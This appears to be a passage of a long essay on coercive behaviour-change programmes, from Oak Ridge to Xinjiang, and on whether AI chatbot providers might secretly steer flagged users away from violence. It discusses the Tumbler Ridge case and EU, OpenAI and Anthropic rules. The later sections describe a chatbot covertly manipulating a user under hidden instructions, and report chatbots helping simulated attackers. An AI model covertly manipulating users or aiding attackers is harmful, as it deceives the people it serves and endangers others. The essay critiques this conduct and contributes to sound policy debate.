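Oak Ridge was the maximum-security division of a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. According to *Confronting the figure of the “mad scientist” in psychedelic history*, about 250 men lived there by the 1960s, and most could expect to stay for life. In 1965 the superintendent, Barry Boyd, hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to give them a chance of release.

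Barker had too few staff for ordinary psychotherapy, so he had the patients treat one another, an idea he took from British therapeutic communities. He then added three programmes those communities had never used. Morgan (2020), the judge who tried a later lawsuit, describes them in detail in *Barker v. Barker*.

In Defence Disruptive Therapy, patients took drugs such as scopolamine, amphetamines and LSD, which Barker hoped would break down their psychological defences. Some became delirious, and staff often left the job of watching them to fellow patients, who were sometimes strapped to them at the wrist. In the Total Encounter Capsule, groups of naked men spent up to eleven days in a windowless room measuring eight feet by ten. The light was always on, and they drank liquid food through straws in the wall. One of the defence's experts agreed that forced nudity was degrading and said its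 purpose was to weaken the men's mental defences.

The third programme, MAPP, was for patients who disrupted the others. It began with several days of solitary confinement. After that, a man sat on a bare floor with his legs straight out for sessions of about four hours, and could move only four times, with permission from a patient called the "teacher". To leave, he needed fourteen perfect days in a row, and one slip of the tongue was enough to disqualify a day. A man with a 90% chance of a perfect day would have needed about 34 days on average, and a man with an 80% chance would have needed about 109.

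Committees of patients recommended who should take which drug and who should go to MAPP, and staff gave final approval. The unit had three nurses for 150 patients. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who ran the unit for a time, agreed in court that the "teachers" were psychopaths "nine times out of ten".

Patients signed consent forms for the drugs and the Capsule. But Gary Maier, the psychiatrist who succeeded Barker, called the programmes a "principal door to freedom" and conceded that men who stayed out of them could expect a decade or more in maximum security. Barker admitted that some patients might just have wanted to get high. Maier admitted that he, Barker and Boyd had believed they didn't need consent.

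In 1975 Maier gave LSD to 26 men at once. The attendants, who had to keep order among them, eventually rebelled, and the LSD sessions ended. Other parts of the programmes continued until the hospital restructured the unit in 1983.

### Which patients got worse

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, followed 176 men who had spent at least two years in the unit. They matched most of these men with untreated men of similar age, offence and criminal history, nearly all of whom had gone to prison instead. They used a checklist to identify psychopathic men, those with traits such as callousness, deceitfulness and lack of remorse. The table gives the share of each group who committed another violent offence over about ten years, as reported by Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002) in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent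 Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 55% | 77% |
| Other men | 39% | 22% |

The programme seems to have made psychopathic men more violent and the others less violent. If these differences are real, the programme would have lowered the overall rate of violence as long as fewer than about 44% of the men were psychopathic. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate could then have called the programme a success.

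The study did not assign men at random, so hidden differences between the groups may explain part of the result. It also can't show which part of the programme did the harm. Skeem and colleagues point out that staff sent psychopathic men to the disciplinary programme and to seclusion more often, and that men punished in these ways were more likely to reoffend. Few therapies involve LSD and a locked room, so the study is weak evidence that therapy in general makes psychopaths worse, though people often cite it for that claim. In Skeem and colleagues' own study of 871 ordinary psychiatric patients, psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent with enough treatment.

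### Half a century before a judgment

Twenty-eight former patients sued in 2000, and the trial started in 2019. By the time the judge, Morgan, ruled in June 2020, eight of them had died. Morgan found that the doctors and the province had breached their duty to act in the patients' interests, and that consent at Oak Ridge fell well below the standards of the time.

McKiernan (2022) reports in *Court of Appeal decision 'monumental victory' for psychiatric patients* that the awards ranged from $1,000 to $2.7 million. Ontario had argued that a duty to the patients would conflict with its duty to protect the public from dangerous offenders. The appeal judges replied that a hospital treating a detained patient must act "solely in the patient's best interests". They upheld most of the judgment, including punitive damages for 14 men. The litigation ended when the Supreme Court of Canada refused to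 hear a further appeal in *His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker* (2023).

According to Blaney McMurtry's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2022), the appeal judges also corrected Morgan's finding that the drugs had turned one patient into a rapist and mass murderer, since the man had committed dangerous sexual crimes before he arrived. The judges held the doctors liable for battery only towards the nine men to whom the doctors had personally given drugs, because battery requires direct interference with someone's body and the doctors had worked through other people in the Capsule and MAPP. The doctors were still liable for those programmes because they had a duty to act in the patients' interests.

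### Hormones and electric shocks for gay men

Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. In March 1952 a court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for his relationship with another man. He avoided prison by accepting a year of oestrogen treatment, which made him impotent and caused his breasts to grow. He also lost his security clearance because of the conviction. He died of cyanide poisoning in June 1954, and the coroner recorded a verdict of suicide. The treatment had ended more than a year earlier, so it is uncertain whether it contributed to his death. He received a royal pardon in 2013.

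Many other men had treatment without a court order. In 2004 the *BMJ* published interviews by Glenn Smith, Annie Bartlett and Michael King with 29 people whom doctors and psychologists had tried to make heterosexual, mostly in the 1960s and early 1970s. In the most common method, patients looked at pictures of men and women and received electric shocks when they saw men. Others took apomorphine, the drug that staff in Iowa used to make inmates vomit. A few had chosen treatment over prison, but most had responded to pressure from their families and to their own distress. Many later had happy relationships with men, but most were still distressed to some degree by the treatment.

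A companion paper reported interviews with 30 professionals, whose methods had little evidence behind them. The people who came forward for these interviews may not be typical, but their accounts show that someone can ask for treatment without any threat from the state and later see that the problem was other people's contempt.

Other countries used surgery. Chew and colleagues report that Nazi Germany castrated more than 2,800 sex offenders under court orders between 1934 and 1944, and that some places have used castration against homosexuality.

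### Sterilising habitual criminals

Supporters of sterilisation believed that criminal tendencies were inherited, and wanted to prevent the birth of people who would have them. The operation doesn't change a man's own motives, but Harry Sharp, a prison doctor in Indiana who began performing vasectomies on inmates in 1899, reported that it also improved their health and temper. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, most of them in institutions for the mentally ill or disabled.

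A 1935 Oklahoma law let the state sterilise people with three convictions for serious crimes "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had stolen chickens and committed two armed robberies. The jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his health, and he had no chance to argue that his children would not inherit a tendency to steal. The law exempted embezzlers, so the state could sterilise a man for stealing chickens three times but not for embezzling three times. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law because of this unequal treatment, before Skinner was sterilised. The Court left standing its 1927 decision in *Buck v. Bell*, which had allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman in a state institution.

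### Diagnosing dissent

From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet authorities sent many dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. The psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his followers had developed the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". Doctors could apply it to people without hallucinations and count a wish to reform society as a symptom. In 1968 the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya joined a small protest in Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In 1970 a court found her insane and sent her to a special hospital in Kazan, where staff gave her the antipsychotic drug haloperidol. She was released in 1972.

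Dissidents held in Soviet psychiatric hospitals could often improve their chances of release by agreeing that they had been ill. Foreign psychiatrists protested for years, and in 1983 the Soviet psychiatric society left the World Psychiatric Association when it was likely to be expelled. It rejoined in 1989 after its representatives acknowledged that abuses had occurred.

Russian courts have again used compulsory psychiatric treatment against critics since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, including Viktoria Petrova of St Petersburg, who faced charges over anti-war posts. In 2025 Mariana Katzarova, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Russia, reported that the authorities were using punitive psychiatry to silence opponents of the war. There are far fewer known cases than in Soviet times.

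### "Transformation" in Xinjiang

For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, China. The app fed data to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that flagged people for investigation. The behaviour it treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and seldom talking to neighbours. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to centres for what they called education and training.

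The Chinese government said the centres where it held Uyghurs and other Muslims taught Mandarin, law and job skills to counter extremism. Leaked instructions for running them told staff to prevent escapes and to score detainees on their ideological "transformation". In August 2022, the UN human rights office published an assessment based partly on interviews with 26 people who had been in such centres. About two thirds described treatment that would amount to torture or other abuse. Many said staff had regularly given them injections or pills without explaining what they were. The office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

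China rejected this conclusion. It had announced in December 2019 that all the "trainees" had graduated, but the UN office could not confirm that the centres had closed.

### Failures that recurred

Describing a programme as treatment or education often kept judges from reviewing it. The district court treated Mackey's case as only a medical dispute. When the BBC asked Boyd in 1975 whether Oak Ridge brainwashed its patients, he said the unit used "somewhat similar techniques", including group pressure, drugs and sleep deprivation, but added, "We don't use the term." In Xinjiang, officials called the people in the centres students and held them without a criminal trial.

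The programmes also came to cover more kinds of people. A study commissioned by Ontario's ombudsman in 1977 found that a patient at Oak Ridge could be sent to MAPP for not mixing or talking enough. The psychiatrist John Gunn visited around 1970 and met a young man rolling on the floor in a drug-induced delirium. Staff told Gunn that the man's offence was repeatedly stealing money from his mother. In Xinjiang, a campaign against terrorism came to target people who prayed or avoided their neighbours.

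These programmes tended to grow because officials looked for a trait underlying the violence, such as extremism or an antisocial personality. These traits are vaguer than violence and much more common, so officials could find them in people who had never hurt anyone.

People in several programmes could get out only by seeming to have changed. In a staff discussion at Oak Ridge in June 1977, Tate said that patients who had asked to leave treatment and been refused were now "more positive towards treatment". The staff did not appear to recognise that patients who wanted to go home had a strong reason to sound positive. A Soviet dissident whose doctors were waiting for her to admit that she was ill had a similar reason to say so.

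The people who ran the programmes also judged the results. Barker reported in a medical journal that 90% of patients had found the Capsule helpful, but their release could depend on his recommendation. Sharp likewise assessed the vasectomies he performed. When Maier and Tate submitted an article on their LSD programme for violent men to a journal in 1979, a reviewer asked why they hadn't measured the patients' aggression before and after.

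For the same reason, the harm often became known only years later. The results for psychopathic men at Oak Ridge appeared nine years after the unit's restructuring, and the British interviews appeared three or four decades after most of the treatments. The people harmed were prisoners, patients or men whom the law treated as criminals, so others had little reason to believe them. Mackey had to draft his first complaint himself.

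### Whether a careful programme would go the same way

These abuses happened in democracies as well as in Xinjiang and the Soviet Union. California, Oklahoma, Ontario and Britain all had elections and independent courts, so defenders of treatment can blame only some of the abuses on bad regimes. Political aims can also enter medicine in a democracy. *Psychosurgery for Political Purposes* (Breggin, 1975) describes how three American doctors responded to the riots of 1967 with a letter to a medical journal, calling for studies to find and treat people with "low violence thresholds" before they caused further tragedies. A year later two of the doctors wrote that brain dysfunction was as important as poverty in provoking "social protest and urban riots". Congress then directed $500,000 to their research on violence.

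Breggin campaigned against psychosurgery, and one of the doctors said that critics had badly misread the letter. Breggin also gives no example of a surgeon operating on a rioter. So this is evidence that a category was beginning to widen, and that critics were free to object before it widened further. The type of government seems to have affected how abuses ended more than whether they began.

A second reply is that the abuses resulted from bad science. This is somewhat persuasive for Oak Ridge, where Maier prepared patients for LSD with a reading list that contained religious texts and counterculture authors but no medical literature. Some modern methods are also easier to reverse. For example, anti-libidinal drugs are easier to reverse than castration.

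But bad science is easier to recognise afterwards. The ombudsman's study warned that MAPP was open to abuse but also called the unit "an exciting program which has the hallmark of being right". Better science would not have helped Gorbanevskaya, and it matters more who chooses a method's targets when the method is more effective. If Soviet doctors had had a safe drug that removed the wish to protest, they could have silenced more people with less pain and fewer complaints.

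Defenders also point out that guards and officials have abused ordinary imprisonment, yet few people conclude that all prisons should close. That is a fair objection to banning every attempt at change because of Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge and similar cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often such programmes go badly. The therapy trial in Monrovia and the Swedish trial of degarelix were also meant to make people less dangerous, but their participants had volunteered and could leave, and no comparable abuse followed.

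Still, unlike most prisoners beaten by guards, people whose wishes a programme has changed may not want the abuse to stop. The programme's staff may take this as a sign of success, as the staff at Oak Ridge did.

The record is therefore not enough to predict that the programme in the parole case would become abusive, but it does show which features to worry about. The prisoner can leave and keep his ordinary release date, which no patient at Oak Ridge could count on. But the board wants to change his wish to be feared, a trait he shares with plenty of prisoners who have never stabbed anyone. If the programme seemed to work, the board would be under pressure to extend it to them.

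### What AI would make easier or harder

AI would make it much easier to change people on a large scale. Oak Ridge held about 250 men, while the platform in Xinjiang flagged almost a hundred times as many people in a single week. Officials there needed buildings and guards to act on the flags, but a chatbot provider could start trying to change people the same evening it flagged them.

Using AI to change people would also require fewer people to cooperate. Attendants at Oak Ridge helped end the LSD sessions by rebelling, and in Michigan a lawyer learned of the planned brain surgery on John Doe and told a newspaper. A handful of engineers could run the secret programme in the flagged-user case, so fewer people might refuse to take part or leak it. The same engineers could widen its target from violence to protest by editing a sentence in the chatbot's instructions.

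Secrecy would also be easier. Oak Ridge's patients knew where they were and could describe their treatment in court decades later, but the warehouse worker would have nothing to describe. The law might also protect him less, since a chatbot touches nobody and the Canadian judges rejected the battery claim even where the doctors had acted through other patients. The judges based their decision on the duty that doctors and hospitals owe to patients, and it is much less certain that a chatbot provider owes its users a similar duty.

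On the other hand, some of the cruelty at Oak Ridge came from giving patients power over one another, and a chatbot can't strap people to strangers or make them sit on a cold floor. A provider could also keep every conversation and every version of the chatbot's instructions. Investigators could then see what the chatbot said to each person, what it was meant to achieve, and when that aim changed. The Oak Ridge plaintiffs won partly because so many records survived, including some 120,000 pages in the trial's database.

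But the Oak Ridge programmes lasted for more than fifteen years even though their doctors published articles about them and television crews filmed them. In Xinjiang, detailed records helped officials decide whom to detain. Logs protect people only if someone outside the programme can read them and has the power to stop the programme. The prisoner in the parole case could at least give his transcripts to a lawyer.

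## Less intrusive responses and the limits set on AI systems

The provider in the flagged-user case had milder options than secretly trying to change the warehouse worker. It could have refused to help him, argued with him openly, offered him a counsellor or asked a specialist to follow the case. It could also have called the police, which intrudes more but at least happens in the open.

### From refusing help to steering in secret

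Refusing to help is the least intrusive response, because it doesn't alter the user's wishes or invade their privacy. It can keep maps and weapons advice from an attacker, though it sometimes frustrates a novelist. But Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that in the test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, eight of the ten chatbots helped simulated attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time. Even if a chatbot had refused, the warehouse worker could have found out when the car park empties by going to look.

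Open argument can do more, because it gives the user a reason to stop. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude discouraged the supposed attackers in 76% of its responses, and no other chatbot did so consistently. That figure measures what the chatbot wrote, not what a real attacker would have done. But a user may feel lectured and leave. Argument also works less well when the user has his facts right, and this man's supervisor may really have humiliated him in front of his shift.

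A referral places almost no burden on the user and can connect them with someone who will still be available next month. It usually fails because people ignore it, as nearly everyone did in the New Zealand programme. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the success of ThroughLine's planned tool may depend on follow-up and the quality of the services users are referred to.

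A human reviewer can notice that a user is writing a thriller, or that a vague complaint has turned into a plan. But review also means that a stranger reads private conversations, most of them harmless. It fails if the reviewer just trusts the software, or if the company does nothing about a danger the reviewer sees.

Only the police can physically stop an attack. In the earlier illustration, good reviewers reduced 1,009 flagged users per million to 108, of whom 100 were harmless. At those invented rates, a provider with 500 million users that reported everyone left after review would send the police 54,000 names a year, 50,000 of them harmless. Some of those people would get an armed visit or a lasting record. The police could also lack the time to investigate each name properly and so miss the eight real attackers in every 108.

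One advantage of covert steering is that it reaches people who would refuse every offer. Suppose a quarter of the flagged users would accept an open programme, and that it works as well as the average programme for offenders. If there are nine attackers among the flagged users, the open programme would prevent about 0.3 attacks per million users, while a covert programme that reached all of them and worked equally well would prevent about 1.1. In this example, choosing the open programme would mean about 0.8 more attacks per million users, which may harm people other than the users who refused.

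The comparison assumes that people keep confiding in the chatbot. If users learned that it might secretly try to change their motives, those with something to hide would have the most reason to stop confiding in it. The provider would then lose the warnings that every other response depends on, including the call to the police.

Covert steering can be considered more intrusive than a police report because the warehouse worker can't challenge a change he never notices. A police report can lead to a man losing his job or his liberty, but he will usually find out about a police visit, and he can hire a lawyer and complain.

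### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

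OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), and the company banned the account. OpenAI confirmed that staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not warrant it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI found that account only after the police had published her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

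Accounts of the June decision differ. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, said the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The plaintiffs allege that the company's own investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. British Columbia also alleges in its lawsuit that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, traces this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

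The two accounts are partly compatible, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack came eight months after the flag, so a rule requiring imminence would probably have ruled out involving the police, even if everyone had applied it honestly. It would also rule out involving them in the warehouse worker's case. A rule without that requirement would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, along with many more who are only angry.

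Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police might have found no crime in the conversations, or visited once and closed the case. But the ban didn't prevent it, and it seems to have left OpenAI knowing less about her.

### The lawsuits and what changed

The mother of Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, filed the first suit in March 2026. According to MCAC's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* (2026), she also alleges that ChatGPT's design risked making users psychologically dependent on it. Seven families later sued in federal court in California, and 30 more people, including teachers and students, followed in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The province sued on 21 September. It wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and damages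 for costs such as a replacement school.

California law already requires something similar of psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot provider has no licence and has never met its users, but it may know as much about their intentions as a therapist would. If courts extended the duty to providers, the supervisor in the flagged-user case would be the kind of identifiable victim it protects.

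OpenAI announced "immediate steps" in February. It promised the Canadian government that it would get better at catching people who evade bans and "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders". In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2026). The province alleges that the company never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

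Less seems to have changed on the government's side. Canada's federal government threatened in February to intervene, but in September British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, still spoke of an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*).

### The case against cutting users off

ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, thinks governments could make things worse by pressing platforms to cut off users who raise sensitive subjects. He points out that people in distress tell a chatbot things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. The Reuters story also cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that when platforms moderated militant content more heavily, sympathisers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram.

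Taylor has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells the alternative to cutting people off, but the Tumbler Ridge case partly supports him. Van Rootselaar did not even need to find another service after her account was closed. But the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT gave her "information, guidance, and assistance". If that is true, leaving her account open would have been no safer unless the chatbot had behaved very differently.

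A provider could refuse all help with weapons and targets but keep the conversation open and have a specialist follow it, instead of banning the user or leaving the account unrestricted. This would be better than a ban if the refusals are reliable. If they aren't, a ban would at least delay an attacker.

### Whether Article 5(1)(a) covers a change meant to protect others

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation as well as the crime prediction covered by Article 5(1)(d). Article 5(1)(a) has several conditions, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that all of them must hold. In simplified form:

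1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

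The secret programme seems to meet the first three. The chatbot keeps its name and friendly tone while its replies follow a hidden plan to make the worker drop an idea he would otherwise have kept. The provider can't use good intentions as a defence, since the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate.

The fourth condition, significant harm, is the difficult one. A man steered away from stabbing his supervisor has avoided prison, and the supervisor is alive, so the provider will argue that the steering harmed nobody. One could answer that secretly altering someone's motives is itself a significant harm. But the legislators listed distortion and harm separately, and if every distortion counted as harm, the fourth condition would be redundant. A court would therefore probably look for some injury beyond the distortion itself.

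A court might find harm among the users who posed no threat. The Commission's guidelines count psychological harm, and a chatbot that responds coldly whenever a lonely man mentions his grievance could well cause some. Suppose it seriously harms 1% of the people it steers. Each user would have a 1% chance of being harmed, which is hardly "reasonably likely", but about ten of the 1,009 flagged users would be harmed. The article mentions groups as well as individuals, so much depends on whether a court considers the risk to each person or the harm across the group. If it considers the group, preventing an attack elsewhere would not obviously excuse the provider, because the article contains no exception for manipulation that protects others.

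The Act's recitals do leave room for lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy given with explicit consent. This doesn't help the provider, because the warehouse worker is not a patient and hasn't consented.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm follows. Losing a warehouse job might count as such a situation, but loneliness alone probably doesn't. Because of the harm requirement, covert steering may be legal in Europe if it causes no provable harm. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

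### The rules companies write for their own models

OpenAI's rules are stricter than the Act on this point because they don't depend on harm. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets red lines for every deployment, including that its models may not be used for "manipulation" or "for undermining human autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). For ChatGPT, OpenAI also promised to be transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages (hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot), like the one that makes up the secret programme.

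OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged.

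Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage that closely fits the flagged-user case. OpenAI writes that a model undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment when it "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that he could regret it and help him think. It should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. The chatbot may therefore openly ask the warehouse worker what he wants his life to look like at thirty, but it may not assume the answer and secretly work towards it.

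Harm minimisation is also one of the five values, and someone at OpenAI could object that a life matters more than a user's agency. But the Spec already has ways of minimising harm, such as refusing to help, and an exception for every user who might be dangerous would remove most of the red line's protection.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the basic interests of the people using it. Claude should also point people to emergency services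 when a life is at risk.

These documents have two weaknesses as safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Each company also wrote its own rules and can rewrite them. A provider that wanted to start a secret programme would first have to break or edit its promise, though outsiders like Mowshowitz can notice edits to a public document. Providers of models without such a document have not made this commitment.

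### UNESCO on brains and the Council of Europe on prisons

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning technology that reads or acts on the nervous system. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and to require free and informed consent. The recommendation isn't binding, and it would apply much more directly to a prison that stimulated inmates' brains than to a chatbot that only talked to them. A government could therefore follow it carefully when using electrodes but ignore it when using a chatbot for the same purpose.

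In October 2024, the Council of Europe adopted another non-binding recommendation, on AI in prisons and probation. Under the draft by Klarin, Puolakka and Miró Llinares (2023), in *Ethical and Organisational Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, services should use AI only where strictly necessary and in the way that least affects human rights. The draft also provides that prisoners should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them, and should be able to complain and have a human review the result, and that commercial secrecy should not block public scrutiny.

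The programme in the parole case would meet much of this. It fits least well with the principle that AI should assist staff and not replace them, because the psychologist explains the programme at the start but the chatbot then conducts about 78 hours of sessions alone. A prison would go against the draft if it used the programme to save on therapists, but not if it added the programme to ordinary therapy. Klarin and colleagues also wanted the private companies that supply such systems to be driven by rehabilitation and community safety, not profit, though a company's motives are hard to check.

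### Objections from people who wanted to be persuaded

In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor. Many members were angry when the moderators revealed the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

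These people had asked others to change their minds, so they can't have objected to persuasion itself. They objected to being deceived and to being experimented on without their knowledge. Angry comments are poor evidence of how many people mind, since those who don't care rarely comment. Some users would surely accept a little secret steering if it prevented a shooting. But a provider can't treat users' silence as approval when they don't know they are being steered.

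### The flagged-user case with an open offer

Suppose that, on the night the employee read the excerpts, the provider had instead set the chatbot to tell the worker that his messages about the supervisor worried the company and that an employee had read some of them. The chatbot would refuse to answer questions about the car park or the police. It would offer to put him through to a counsellor, or to spend up to five weeks talking with him about the supervisor, with the stated aim of helping him let go of revenge. If he said no, he could keep using it for job applications. It would also tell him that the company would call the police if he seemed about to attack someone.

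| Rule | Covert steering | Open offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Meets the first three conditions, so illegal if significant harm is likely | Not covered, since the technique is neither hidden nor deceptive |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Breaks the red line on manipulation and the promise of transparency | Complies if the chatbot helps him reflect and leaves the decision to him |
| Anthropic's constitution | Fails the disclosure test | Complies if the arguments are honest |
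| UNESCO's recommendation | Not directly covered, but conflicts with its principle of consent | Not directly covered, and consistent with that principle |
| Council of Europe's recommendation | Covers only prisons and probation, where it would break the duty to inform | Would comply there if he could also complain to a human |

The open offer can still go wrong. He may feel accused, delete the account and be angrier than before, which is the escalation Taylor worries about. He may also learn to keep quiet about the car park. An offer can also become manipulative later, for example if the chatbot agrees to talk about revenge but then turns cold whenever he defends it.

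### What an open programme would need

The provider first has to tell him that the programme exists. It should explain the programme's aim and methods, who can read the conversations and when the provider would call the police. It needn't reveal exactly which words trigger a flag, since that would mostly help people avoid detection.

He must also be able to refuse without losing anything. The chatbot should stay as friendly and useful as before, and the provider should not treat his refusal as a sign of guilt. The provider can still act on other evidence. If he writes the next day that he has bought a knife and is going to the car park, it should call the police, whether or not he refused.

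Someone outside the company should review the programme, with access to the chatbot's instructions, a sample of the flags and the complaints. If the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, some OpenAI employees understood the danger but were overruled. A reviewer whom staff could approach directly would have given them another way to raise their concerns. The reviewer could also stop the programme if it began to flag protesters.

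The provider must also measure whether the programme works, which takes more than counting the people who stop mentioning their supervisors. Researchers would need about 210,000 flagged users to detect a one-eighth reduction in attacks, according to the earlier estimate. A service that flags 1,009 users per million would need about 208 million users to reach that number, or about 830 million if only a quarter of those flagged accept and the researchers randomise only those who do. Providers would probably have to pool their results. In the meantime, they could publish how many people they flag, how many accept, how many reach a counsellor and how many complain, while acknowledging that none of these figures measures violence prevented.

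Finally, the programme should stop after five weeks unless he asks to continue, and the provider should remove the flag at that point unless there is new evidence. Without an end date, the provider would have to decide when he had changed enough, and if he never attacked anyone, it would have no obvious point at which to stop.
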